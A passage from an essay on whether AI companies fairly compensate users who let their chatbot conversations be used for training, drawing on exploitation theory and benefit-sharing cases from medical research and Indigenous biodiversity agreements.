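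In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages at different stages of training and found that models can forget sensitive text on their own if it does not appear again in the training data. That might protect someone whose conversation came early in a long training run, but users cannot choose when their data is used, and a model stops forgetting when its training ends.

A regulator can demand more than a user can. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete their algorithms as well as the personal information they had used to train AI systems. Withdrawal is therefore technically possible if a company gives up the whole model, but no company would do this because one contributor had changed her mind.

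Withdrawal from medical research is also incomplete. A volunteer who leaves UK Biobank can have her samples destroyed and stop any new use of her data, but UK Biobank cannot remove her data from analyses that researchers have already finished. Most ethicists accept this. An AI company could similarly promise to leave a user's conversations out of its next model, but Meta does not clearly offer even that, since its permission to use the conversations outlasts the account. A trained model also stays in use, whereas a finished analysis makes no further use of the volunteer's data. It therefore seems reasonable to ask AI companies to tell users, before they agree, that withdrawing can at most stop future training.

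### Is each contribution too small to matter?

Defenders of pay-with-data pricing can reply that no single conversation makes any difference. Meta trained Llama 3, one of its earlier models, on about 15 trillion tokens. An average conversation on the farm app has 11,000 tokens, less than a billionth as many.

Wei and colleagues tested this reply. They trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same sensitive passages mixed in, and found that the models memorised a passage less well when the rest of the dataset was larger. Commercial datasets are bigger still, so dilution probably makes it very unlikely that a model will repeat a remark that one farmer made once. Dilution also means that no individual farmer noticeably influences how the model behaves.

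Dilution protects repeated text much less. The farm app may send the same instructions to Meta with every conversation, about 1,000 times a month. Unless Meta removes the duplicates, a model is much more likely to memorise those instructions than anything a farmer types. A huge original dataset also gives little protection if a company later fine-tunes the model on a small set of conversations.

Some risks and objections don't depend on the size of the dataset. Meta's staff can read a conversation during a policy review, and a hacker can steal it from storage. A novelist who objects to helping Meta at all has the same objection whether her share of the training data is a tenth or a billionth.

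Mixing one person's data with many others' does not protect the group, either. One Havasupai donor's blood added little to the migration research, but the conclusions were about the whole tribe. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows mathematically that when many people share a trait and each person's data is an imperfect sign of it, a company learns almost as much without any one person's data as with it. A farmer who refuses can keep his own words out of the model, but he barely changes what Meta could learn about farmers like him.

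## Can a bargain that helps both sides be exploitative?

Suppose the programmer with the farm app understands Meta's terms and accepts them freely, and every farmer who uses the app has agreed to them too. She and Meta both gain from the contributor tier. She might still complain that Meta gains far more than she does, and that it can do so only because she is poor. Many philosophers think a deal like this can be exploitative, but they disagree about what would make it unfair and about how a company could wrong someone by making her better off.

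### How the programmer and Meta divide the gains

All the figures in this example are invented except the price of $1.20. The programmer would pay up to $8 to use the model for a month if Meta did not train on her conversations. The training costs her $2 in lost privacy. Meta spends $5 on computing to serve her, and her data is worth $30 to the company.

| | Programmer | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Access worth $8.00 | $1.20 in cash and data worth $30.00 |
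| Gives up | $1.20 in cash and $2.00 in privacy | $5.00 in computing |
| Gain | $4.80 | $26.20 |

Together they gain $31.00, of which she gets 15.5 per cent.

The $15.55 discount makes the offer look more generous than it is. She could never have paid $16.75, so she has not saved $15.55. If she refuses the contributor tier she loses access to the model altogether, and with it a gain of $4.80. (This assumes that GPT-5.6 Luna handles the farmers' language badly. If Luna were just as good, she could pay $3.20 for it, keep her privacy and gain exactly the same $4.80.)

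An equal split of the gains, which would give each side $15.50 and require Meta to pay the programmer $9.50 a month to use its model, is a poor test of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) imagines a hiker, lost in the desert, who can get a bottle of water only by paying a seller $1,000. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gains, yet nobody would say that she has exploited the seller. Her share is so large because she was about to die. The programmer's share would also grow if she became more desperate. If she depended on the app for her living and access was worth $80 to her, her share would rise from 15.5 to about 75 per cent without any change in Meta's offer.

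### Unfair prices, unmet needs and domination

Wertheimer avoids this problem by ignoring the shares and looking at the price. He thinks a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where both sides were well informed and neither was under undue pressure. The water would cost a dollar or two in such a market, so the seller has exploited the hiker. In 1661, John Locke similarly thought that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, provided that people there could afford it. But he thought it unfair to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. Meta offers all contributors the same price, so it is more like the corn merchant than the anchor seller.

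A drug company could repeat the Kilifi malaria trial for profit and pay volunteers $4 a day instead of $20. According to Wertheimer, the company would be exploiting them if sponsors competing for well-informed volunteers would pay more. If those sponsors would also pay $4, because many people want the few places, he would consider the payment fair even if the volunteers couldn't live on it. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages often rely on this idea.

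The philosopher Jeremy Snyder thinks the volunteers' poverty matters in itself. He holds that anyone who profits from dealing with people whose basic needs are unmet must make sure those people gain enough to meet their needs. Four dollars a day would then be exploitative if the volunteers could not live on it, even if every other sponsor paid the same. This requirement seems natural for a trial that takes up all of someone's time for 25 days, but it is much harder to apply to small purchases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a poor woman who sells apples. A customer who buys one apple surely does not owe her a year's living, and it's not clear that he owes her a day's. It is also unclear how much of the programmer's living Meta would owe her because she spends $1.20 a month on its model.

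Nicholas Vrousalis thinks that exploitation is a kind of domination, in which one person uses power over another to enrich himself. On his account, the drug company could exploit its volunteers even at $20 a day, if they enrolled because it controlled the only income available to them. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller profits from his customers' hunger, which seems harmless as long as he charges a fair price. How much power Meta has over the programmer depends on its competitors. She can easily switch to another company's model, but that doesn't help her if only Meta's model understands the farmers.

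These disagreements are partly about different ways to take advantage of someone's poverty. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* distinguishes getting a poor person to do something she would not otherwise do from getting her to accept less than a fair price. Meta probably does the first to the programmer, since she would not let it train on her data if she were rich. That would still be true if Meta offered her a better price. But employers do the same to anyone who takes an unpleasant job because she needs the wages, and we don't usually think they have wronged her if the wages are good. So her stronger complaint is about the price.

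### The nonworseness claim

Someone could admit that the price is unfair and still deny that Meta does anything wrong:

1. Meta may ignore the programmer, because it has no duty to sell her anything.
2. The contributor tier is better for her than being ignored. She agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If it is permissible to ignore someone, it is also permissible to make a deal with her that she agrees to, that leaves her better off and that harms nobody else.
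4. Therefore, it is permissible for Meta to offer her the contributor tier.

The third premise depends on what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, that a voluntary deal benefiting both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal. Guzmán and Munger (2019) give the reasoning in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*: if two people each have the right to walk away, it can't be immoral for them to benefit each other instead.

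The second premise is true here only because we assumed that all the farmers had agreed. In practice they may know nothing about the training, and some of them would lose privacy without getting any of the discount. The nonworseness claim does not cover deals that harm other people, so a company can rely on it much less when a developer supplies other people's conversations than when a contributor supplies only her own.

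Matt Zwolinski defends the claim with the example of people who sell electrical generators at inflated prices after a disaster. We don't usually blame people who stay at home and sell nothing. The buyers would rather pay too much for a generator than have none, so it is hard to see how the sellers are behaving worse than the people who stayed at home. Likewise, an AI company that offers poor developers nothing they can afford attracts none of the criticism that Meta does. But even Zwolinski thinks some beneficial deals are wrong, such as rescuing a woman stranded in the desert in exchange for everything she owns.

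Wertheimer named the nonworseness claim but rejects it, as Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. Wertheimer treats how wrong a deal is separately from whether anyone should stop it. A government can't force the generator sellers to turn up, so they may stay at home if it caps their prices. This gives defenders of pay-with-data pricing a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the price is fair.

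#### Is it permissible to ignore her?

Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, rejects the first premise. In his main example, a stranger needs $1,000 for treatment to save his eyesight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. His work is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you could do so without making anyone worse off. He concludes that exploiting the stranger and ignoring him are both wrong.

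With the invented figures, Meta could pay the programmer $25 a month and be no worse off than if it had ignored her. Horton's principle would require Meta to make her a better offer only if losing the app would be a significant harm. It probably would not be if the app is a sideline, but might be if she lives on what it earns. The principle would also count against companies that could serve poor customers at no cost and choose not to.

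In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz objects that a break-even deal is not always possible. He gives the example of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, with no prospect of permanent residence. The government would have to weigh economic growth against benefits to the workers, and it probably has little idea which terms would leave it no worse off. Meta could have the same difficulty, since it may not know what a contributor's data is worth.

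#### Can a deal be wrong if it is better than ignoring her?

Other critics, such as Bailey, reject the third premise, that an act must be permissible if it is better than some other permissible act. An example of Horton's, which Muñoz also discusses, shows why. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one of them by holding open a small escape route, or both by holding open a larger one. Either would crush both your arms. You may do neither, because nobody has to give up their arms. But it would be wrong to save only one child, even though that child would be far better off than if you had done nothing.

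Muñoz explains that you have a right to avoid the sacrifice but no right to waste it. Similarly, Meta's right not to deal with the programmer does not give it a right to exploit her. Muñoz only has to say that the excuse for ignoring her does not apply to exploiting her, not that exploiting her is worse.

The children's case is a good reason to doubt the third premise as a general rule. But it differs importantly from the programmer's case, because you can save the second child without giving up anything extra, whereas Meta would have to give up part of its $26.20 to pay the programmer more. Muñoz accepts that his reply explains how exploitation could be wrong but not why it is wrong.

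*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that factory owners owe their workers a fair wage even though they have no obligation to hire anyone. Many duties are conditional in this way. For example, nobody has to take in a lodger, but anyone who does must keep the house safe. Defenders of low wages would accept that duty but ask why paying a fair wage should also be a condition of hiring someone.

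The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson has suggested a compromise. He accepts that if two people could both gain from a deal, at least one such deal must be better than none. But he does not think every such deal is, so an unfair deal may be worse than none if a fairer one was available. With the invented figures, a fairer deal was available, because Meta could have charged the programmer nothing and still gained $25. If her data were worth only $4, Meta would gain 20 cents and have almost no room to improve its offer. It seems right that Meta's room to improve the offer should matter. Still, it is odd to tell her that Meta would have behaved better by ignoring her, when she would have lost $4.80. Muñoz can say the offer is wrong without implying that ignoring her would have been better.

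Ferguson has since become more sympathetic to such deals. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, he argues that unfairness cannot explain why mutually beneficial exploitation is wrong, and that many standard examples are not wrong if the consent is valid. If he is right, the programmer's complaint has to be about her consent.

In *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, Malmqvist traces the wrong to injustice outside the deal. He argues that when sponsors move trials to poor countries, exploiting people there can be worse than neglecting them, because sponsors who take advantage of unjust conditions become complicit in the injustice and companies that stay away do not. To use this argument against Meta, a critic would have to show that the programmer is poor because of injustice and that Meta takes advantage of that injustice rather than merely making money from its results. Zwolinski imagines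 a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime but has not exploited the owner. Malmqvist's argument therefore works best against a company that gets unusually good terms because of the injustice, so it too depends on whether the price is fair.

### What is her data worth?

None of this can settle the programmer's complaint without a realistic figure for the value of her data. If it isn't $30, the division of the gains can look completely different:

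| Value of her data to Meta | Meta's gain | Her share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $0.20 | 96% |
| $8.60 | $4.80 | 50% |
| $30.00 | $26.20 | 15.5% |
| $100.00 | $96.20 | 4.8% |

The investor Tunguz estimates the value of the data from Meta's prices. He assumes a customer who sends 30 tokens of input for every token of output. This customer pays an average of $1.35 per million tokens on the standard tier and about $0.10 on the contributor tier. Tunguz takes the difference of $1.24 as the value Meta puts on the data, which comes to about $454,000 a year for a company that uses a billion tokens a day.

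But the difference between the prices can change even if the data stays the same. Heavy caching would cut the programmer's discount from $15.55 to $6.23, although Meta would receive exactly the same conversations. Meta's savings on computing can't make the farmers' questions worth less than half as much. The discount depends on the price of computing, and Meta may have chosen it without working out what the data was worth.

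Customers who can't afford the standard tier complicate things further. When Meta lets one of them use the contributor tier, it gives up no revenue, and with the invented figures it only has to recover the $3.80 that it loses by serving her for $1.20. It also loses a profit of $11.75 on any contributor who would otherwise have paid the standard price. Let *s* be the share of contributors who would have paid it, and suppose that they all use the model as much as the programmer does. The tier then pays for itself if the average contributor's data is worth at least

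$3.80 + *s* × $11.75

This comes to $15.55, the full discount, only if every contributor would otherwise have paid the standard price. If none would have, it is $3.80. Both figures are minimums. Someone who buys a painting for £50 at a market presumably thinks it is worth at least £50, but he may know that it is worth £5,000.

Meta could also offer the discount for reasons unrelated to data, such as price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for much the same product according to what they are willing to pay. Airlines sell cheap tickets with restrictions that business travellers dislike, so that business travellers keep buying expensive ones. A condition that allows training could work the same way, since large companies will pay a lot to protect their secrets and people with small budgets often won't. The request limits fit this explanation, because if Meta mainly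 wanted data, it would have less reason to allow contributors so many fewer requests than other customers. However, it may simply be short of computing power.

Meta may also be offering the discount to gain market share. Developers who build their apps on a cheap model may stay when the price goes up, and Tunguz himself notes that the contributor tier undercuts Meta's rivals. If so, part of the discount is an advertising cost. All of these explanations could be true at once, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much each contributes.

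The price of similar data is a poor guide to what the farmers' data is worth. According to Tunguz, specialist companies charge from $25 to more than $100 an hour for experts to produce training examples, or about $5 to $50 for each checked example of expert reasoning. He compares this with a discount of about 0.4 cents on a 3,000-token exchange and concludes that Meta is getting its data very cheaply. But a company chooses the experts' tasks to improve its models, and somebody checks the results. Most of the farmers' questions about locusts would be worth far less than an expert's example. The invented figure of $30 is 3 cents per conversation, which is more than the discount but a tiny fraction of what an expert's example costs.

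Even Meta may not be able to put a value on one contributor's data. The data has value only if it improves a later model, and how much also depends on other data, Meta's engineers and how well the model sells. Suppose a million contributors like the programmer supplied data worth $30 million a month. The average share would be $30, but if she left, Meta would lose almost nothing, because the others send it very similar conversations.

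This matters a lot for Wertheimer's test, because companies in a competitive market pay for what one more contributor adds. If the programmer's data added $30, competing companies would raise their offers until one paid her about $25 a month to use its model. If it added nothing, they would charge her about $5 to cover the computing, and Meta's price of $1.20 would be generous. Acemoglu and colleagues would say that the second price is unfair, because data is cheap partly because other people have already given away the same information. In her case, though, the contributors may simply be repeating one another.

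The uncertainty also affects who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ferguson's argument that many ordinary deals are probably somewhat unfair, but that we often can't tell which side has gained too much. He therefore thinks that exploitation requires more than an unfair gain: the person who gains must also believe, or be able to realise, that the gain wrongs the other side. Meta, unlike the programmer, can compare models trained with and without contributors' conversations. If it found that the data was worth many times what it gave up, it could not claim ignorance, and if it never checked, it might still be negligent.

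### Too little or too much?

Critics can accuse Meta of undue inducement if it responds to the complaint with a larger discount, and of exploitation if it offers a smaller one. Medical researchers have faced this dilemma for decades. Anomaly and Savulescu think the common complaint that large payments exploit the poor "goes the wrong way", since the poor are exploited when they get too little. They want a fair minimum payment and no maximum. Al and colleagues quote other defenders of generous payment, who want review committees to stop assuming payments are too high and ask "whether payments are high enough".

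There is a good argument, however, that only one of the two accusations can decide what a company should do. Some conversations, such as a question about locusts, would be reasonable to share without any discount. On Emanuel's definition, nobody can be unduly induced to share them, because they carry no serious risk. The only remaining complaint is that the contributor gets too little, so Meta should pay her more. But if it would be unreasonable for an asylum seeker to share the account of her escape without a discount, a fairer price does not help, because a larger payment only makes her more likely to take the risk. Meta should keep that conversation out of training at any price. Price therefore matters only for conversations that are safe to share, where the main danger is paying too little.

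Al and colleagues would disagree. They would say that a larger discount would make it harder for the novelist who objects to AI companies to refuse, even if her conversations are harmless. They would also say that the discount cannot be exploitatively small if it is only an incentive. Research ethics professionals also treat incentives differently from other payments. In an American survey of 610 of them, 97 per cent accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers for their expenses, but only 58 per cent accepted paying people to motivate them to join.

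Meta's discount looks more like payment for goods than an incentive, because contributors supply material every month that Meta can use to build products, and the discount grows with the amount they supply. Payment for goods can certainly be too low, so the discount is harder for Meta to defend than a mere incentive would be. The point about the novelist is harder to answer, because as long as she can't afford the standard tier, whatever Meta does to give contributors a fairer return also increases what she loses by refusing.

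Unlike the sponsor of a trial, Meta also sets the price that users pay if they refuse. Suppose that it made the contributor tier free and cut the standard price of the programmer's monthly use from $16.75 to $6. With the invented figures, she would gain $6 as a contributor, instead of $4.80 now. If she refused to let Meta train on the conversations, she would gain $2 on the standard tier, so she would lose only $4 by refusing. The deal would be better for her and easier to turn down. Meta would still gain $25 a month if she accepted, but it would collect $10.75 less from every customer with the same usage who now pays the standard price.

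## What is owed to the people and communities who supply the data

Even if Meta gave the programmer a fairer deal, the farmers would get nothing from Meta itself, nor would neighbours who speak the same language but have never used the app. Medical research has a similar problem. A sponsor can pay every volunteer generously and then sell the drug they helped test at a price nobody in their country can afford. Benefit-sharing means giving research participants or their communities a share of what the research produces. Bioethicists have proposed two main rules for what a rich sponsor owes when it runs a trial in a poor country.

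### Reasonable availability and fair benefits

"Reasonable availability" requires that if a trial shows a product works, people in the community that hosted the trial can get it. The requirement is meant to stop companies from testing drugs on poor people when only richer people will ever take them.

The reasonable availability rule is hard to apply to research that yields no product. The malaria researchers in Kilifi were studying immune responses, so they had no vaccine to provide. *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004) argued that the rule is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It could block a useful early study, yet a sponsor could satisfy it by supplying one drug to a town that took large risks and needed a clinic far more.

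The alternative, "fair benefits", came out of a 2001 conference in Malawi, where more than 30 researchers from Africa and the United States proposed that host communities should decide whether they were getting enough. The journalist Katie Mantell reported that the benefits could include treatment, training for health workers, better medical facilities and jobs. The proposal also required that the community be a real partner, involved in planning and free to refuse, and that there be a public record of such agreements so that communities can compare them. *Benefit sharing*, a review of the concept, explains that this approach focuses on the amount of benefit rather than the type, and that higher risks call for larger benefits.

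### Communities that bid against one another

The philosophers Alex London and Kevin Zollman objected that a sponsor can often choose among several communities and give the trial to the one that asks for the least.

Suppose a trial is worth $500,000 to a sponsor and three towns could host it. The extra work would cost their clinics $50,000, $60,000 and $80,000. If only the cheapest town were suitable, it and the sponsor might split the $450,000 gain equally, and the town would receive benefits worth $275,000. If all three are suitable, they can undercut each other until the cheapest wins by accepting just under $60,000. That town gains about $10,000 after its costs, and the sponsor gains about $440,000. The town took part freely and is better off, so it may well call the deal fair.

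More bidders make this worse. London and Zollman, in the supplementary material for *Research at the Auction Block*, assume that each community's costs are an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose that these costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and that *n* communities bid. On average, the winner then receives

$200,000 ÷ (*n* + 1)

and spends half of it on hosting the trial:

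| Communities bidding | Benefits the winner receives | Winner's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 9 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 19 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The towns would be paid the same on average whether they submit sealed offers or bid openly, according to auction theory's revenue equivalence theorem. A public record of past deals might stop a town from asking for too little out of ignorance, but it would also show the next town what it has to undercut. The model is less worrying for trials that only a few places can host, such as trials of a treatment for a rare local disease.

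London's alternative bases what is owed on justice instead of bargaining. He argues that people have a claim of justice to institutions, including health services, that protect their basic interests. Research in a poor country is acceptable only if it helps those institutions meet people's needs. On this view, a desperate town is still owed this help even if it would agree to less. It is hard to decide how much of a country's unmet need any one sponsor must address.

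In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, the bioethicist whose talk in Malawi started the approach accepts much of the criticism of it, but still thinks that sponsors should not always have to guarantee access to the product. For example, a Thai trial of Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine, could be justified if it was the best way to build up the country's health infrastructure, even though Thailand had little use for the vaccine. The paper concedes the criticism of dividing benefits according to what each side contributed and risked. The purpose of research is to produce useful knowledge with scarce funds, so judging it is different from working out a fair price for a plumber to fix a tap.

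This argument applies less well to AI companies. Meta trains its models to sell them, so a contributor's complaint about price is much more like the plumber's than a trial volunteer's would be.

### What international guidelines now require

Current guidelines draw on both rules. The 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, issued by CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, require research in poor settings to respond to local health needs or priorities. Sponsors must "make every effort" to make any successful product available to the community as soon as possible, though this is not a guarantee. According to the commentary, the product's price should be reasonable. Sponsors must also help build local research capacity and, in some cases, provide extra benefits such as investment in clinics.

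CIOMS requires a sponsor to negotiate all this with members of the communities that supply the participants, not just with a health ministry. The negotiations must also include, where appropriate, other representatives such as local health authorities and advocacy groups. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) notes that the guidelines now recognise poor settings within rich countries too. A separate guideline forbids choosing participants because their poverty makes them easy to recruit.

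The 2024 revision of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki allows research with particularly vulnerable communities only if it responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Before a clinical trial begins, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants to get any treatment that proves successful if they still need it after the trial, and must explain these arrangements when asking for consent. A research ethics committee can approve exceptions.

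Both documents are about health research, so neither governs a company that trains a chatbot on its customers' conversations. For AI, they are useful mainly as a source of questions a fair provider should be able to answer.

### The Surfaxin trial

In 2001 the American company Discovery Laboratories planned to test Surfaxin, a drug that helps premature babies breathe, in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico. Four similar drugs were already on sale in the United States. Public Citizen's *Description of Efforts to Redesign Surfactant (Surfaxin) Study in Latin America* (2007) reports that the company nevertheless wanted to give a placebo to 325 babies with a potentially fatal breathing disorder, arguing that babies in those countries did not get such drugs anyway. It planned to give every baby in its European trial an active drug.

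Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug* estimated how many of the babies on placebo would die unnecessarily. It assumed that 30 per cent of such babies died in their first month, that the breathing disorder caused half of these deaths, and that treatment reduced mortality by 34 per cent:

325 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 17 deaths

In return, the company offered to train local staff in newborn care and supply Surfaxin to the participating hospitals at reduced cost. Its chief executive later told Public Citizen that, if the drug worked, the company would sell it very cheaply for ten years throughout the countries where it ran the study. That promise comes close to satisfying reasonable availability, and a hospital that had no such drugs might well have considered the whole package a fair benefit.

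But cheap drugs in later years and better-trained nurses would not help a baby who had died on the placebo. Benefits to a community cannot justify withholding an effective treatment from a participant. In April 2001 the company changed the trial's design so that every baby would receive an active drug (Public Citizen, *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned*, 2001).

The drug's later history also shows how little a promise of future supply may be worth. The FDA (2012) approved Surfaxin eleven years after the dispute. *Company Voluntarily Ceases Commercialization of SURFAXIN®* (Discovery Labs, 2015) announced the end of sales only three years later. A hospital that had counted on ten years of cheap supplies from the date of approval would have received them for about three years at most.

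### The San and the hoodia plant

The San of southern Africa have long eaten hoodia, a succulent plant, to stave off hunger and thirst. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Commercial Development of Hoodia* describes how the CSIR, a South African state research body, patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredients in 1995 without asking the San. The CSIR licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a British company, and reportedly told it that the San no longer existed, although there were about 100,000 of them.

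After a British newspaper exposed the deal in 2001, the CSIR agreed to negotiate. It offered the San 3 per cent of its royalties, the San asked for 10, and the two sides settled on 6. The San would also receive 8 per cent of the "milestone" payments that Phytopharm made to the CSIR as development progressed. In return, the San gave up any claim to own the patent and promised not to challenge it.

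The San's 6 per cent share of the CSIR's royalties would amount to between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent of sales, because royalties on medicines typically range from 0.5 to 5 per cent of sales. The researcher Rachel Wynberg estimated that the San would get less than 0.03 per cent.

The San also depended on a product that never reached the market. Their lawyer had expected them to receive about 12 million rand within three or four years of the 2003 agreement. Pfizer had already dropped out, and Unilever stopped after its trials found side effects such as raised blood pressure. In 2010 Phytopharm returned its rights to the CSIR. The San's trust had received 560,000 rand in milestone payments, less than 5 per cent of the amount their lawyer had expected and about 5.60 rand (roughly 80 US cents) for each San person.

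The trust could not pay individuals. Its rules required it to split 75 per cent of its income equally among San councils in Namibia, Botswana and South Africa, so each council's share of the 560,000 rand was 140,000 rand. The rest was for administration and an emergency reserve. Dozens of other companies were selling powdered hoodia, often falsely implying a link to the San, and paid the San nothing. The CSIR's patent covered an extract, so it did not stop anyone from selling the plant itself.

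A later agreement on rooibos tea, from 2019, has paid much more. The industry pays an annual levy of 1.5 per cent on what processors pay farmers, whether or not a new product succeeds. According to the South African Government, the first year's levy raised just over 12.2 million rand, which San and Khoi trusts shared equally. That is more than 20 times what the CSIR's milestone payments had brought the San. But the money may not reach the people who most need it. *Indigenous farmers see little gain from rooibos agreement* (Wynberg, Bam Hutchison and Ives, 2025) reports that small-scale Indigenous farmers still benefit very little and that white people own most of the land on which rooibos grows.

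### Is cheap access itself the benefit?

An AI company can argue that it already does better than this, because its contributors get the product at once, whereas the San waited years for 80 cents each. The programmer's discount is worth nearly 20 times that amount every month. If cheap access is the benefit she most wants, the fair benefits approach gives no reason to insist on a different benefit.

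This argument does not extend to the farmers, who benefit only if the discount keeps the app open or makes it cheaper.

The benefit also has to be weighed against the money Meta can go on earning from a model trained on the conversations. Nobody has promised the programmer, however, that her price will stay at $1.20.

Under the reasonable availability standard, the later models would count as the product of the "trial". Meta has so far met that standard for anyone who can use the contributor tier, since it released Muse Spark 1.3 at the same prices as 1.2. But contributors have to hand over more data to get the new model. This is like a drug company letting former volunteers buy its drug cheaply only if they join another trial. A stricter standard would require Meta to give contributors affordable access to models trained on their data without asking for more data.

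The free subscriptions in India have begun to expire. The Declaration of Helsinki's rule on treatment after a trial suggests that a provider offering cheap access should tell people at the start how long the offer lasts and what they can use afterwards. Many users lose little when it ends, because they can fall back on a weaker free version. The loss is more serious for someone who has built a business or a farm advice service on the better model.

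### Do the models improve in contributors' languages?

CIOMS's test of local need is harder for AI companies to pass. Research fails it if the sponsor intends the knowledge mainly for people other than those it studies. A programmer who contributes coding sessions may well get a better coding model in return. The farmers need a model that understands their language and knows about their crops, but permission to train on their conversations does not commit Meta to improving its models in either respect.

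The farmers' conversations with the app produce about 11 million tokens a month, or 132 million a year, which might be a useful addition to the training data for a language with little text online. However, many of those tokens are repeated instructions and the model's own replies. If the model writes the language badly, training on its replies could reinforce the mistakes. The farmers' own questions and corrections are the valuable part, and engineers would have to separate them from the rest.

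To show whether contributors' languages benefit, a provider could train each new model with and without the contributed conversations, test both versions in those languages, and publish the scores. If the gains were mostly in English, speakers of other languages would have supplied data largely for someone else's benefit.

### Who could speak for the users?

The San could negotiate because they already had organisations to represent them. A regional network founded in 1996 authorised the South African San Council to bargain for San in three countries, and its members agreed to share the proceeds equally instead of arguing over which groups had used hoodia. But the agreement at first left out the Nama and Damara, who also knew the plant. The San had no law to rely on, and their leverage came mainly from the bad publicity the CSIR faced.

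Meta's contributors have no such council. They live in different countries and may have nothing in common except a small budget. The programmer can't represent the farmers either, since her savings depend on their data. A national government could negotiate for them, but it might care more about attracting investment than about speakers of a minority language.

A farmers' cooperative or a language association would be a better candidate, because its members want some of the same things. One farmer's refusal changes little, but a cooperative with 50,000 members could withhold enough data to matter. It would still face London and Zollman's problem if Meta could get equally useful data from another cooperative that asked for less. Several language communities could avoid this by agreeing on minimum terms.

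### Schemes that pay people or protect communities

Karya, an Indian organisation, pays people in poor communities to record speech and do other data work on their phones. The DRK Foundation, which funds it, reports that workers earn $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and that Karya licenses the resulting datasets to companies such as Google and Microsoft. Face2News, an Indian news site, reports that Karya pays workers again whenever it resells their data. The value of these royalties is unclear.

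Some people earn a substantial sum from the work. Binita Bhuyan, who checks data in Assam, had earned $1,500 by the time of Karya's 2025 report, equal to 300 hours' pay at $5 an hour. She says the work takes effort and time, but she can cover some of her family's daily expenses. However, Karya aimed to reach about 2 million workers and distribute more than $20 million over three years. That averages around $10 each, or two hours' pay, so most workers could expect only a little extra money.

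Some communities want control over their data more than payment. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record phrases in te reo Māori. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, permits others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which researchers in South Africa developed for African language data, is more open. Its terms are easier for users in Africa and other developing regions, while users in richer countries are expected to give something back to the communities.

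These licences protect only the datasets they cover. A Māori speaker who chats with a commercial model supplies the same language under the company's terms, and the company doesn't need Te Hiku's permission to train on the chat. The San faced a similar problem when companies sold powdered hoodia outside their benefit-sharing agreement.

### How far recording work resembles chatting

Someone paid by Karya to read sentences aloud knows that she is producing data, does it for the money and usually reveals little about her life beyond her voice. A farmer who asks an AI model about locusts wants an answer, and would ask whether or not anyone trained a model on his question. He may also mention his debts. Pay for recording work is therefore a poor guide to what he should be paid, though it shows that companies will pay for speech in languages for which they lack data.

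If each of the farm app's 1,000 monthly conversations takes five minutes, the farmers' 83 hours would cost about $417 a month at Karya's rate, compared with a discount of $15.55. It would be odd to charge Meta the full $417, because the farmers spend most of that time getting help for themselves. The comparison is fairer when a farmer does extra work at the company's request, such as correcting the model's grammar or rating two answers in his own language. He has as good a claim to wages for that work as Karya's workers have for theirs.

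Royalties are also harder to arrange for chats. Karya can pay its workers again when it sells a dataset, but Meta uses conversations inside its own models and may never sell them separately. A levy like the one on rooibos would avoid the need to trace each conversation's influence. At 1.5 per cent of the standard price, it would raise about 25 cents a month on the programmer's use. For a million developers like her, that would be about $3 million a year, which could pay for 600,000 hours of recordings at Karya's rate, in languages the speakers' own organisations chose.

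## Whose conversations shape a model's values

Contributors might also gain influence over how later models behave, which no levy could give them. If most of the people who let Meta train on their conversations have little money, its models might give more of the answers that poorer people want. That depends on who else supplies conversations and on how Meta's engineers use them.

When several answers are possible, a model tends to favour some over others. For example, it may tend to flatter users or contradict them, help with risky requests or refuse them, and recommend cheap remedies or expensive ones. AI researchers often call these tendencies the model's values, without meaning that it cares about anything.

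### From a farmer's question to a trained model

Suppose a farmer asks the farm app how to get rid of locusts, and the model recommends an insecticide. He replies that nobody in his village can afford it and asks what else works. The next answer suits him better, so he says thank you.

Meta needs permission to train on this exchange, and the programmer gave it when she chose the contributor tier. Users of other services may give permission without choosing to. King and colleagues found that some American companies gave chatbot users no way to opt out of training.

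The company then filters the conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes steps to reduce the personal information in them, and *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the removal of duplicates. Quality filters can also drop messages that are very short, badly spelled or in a language the filters handle poorly, and the farmer's messages might be all three.

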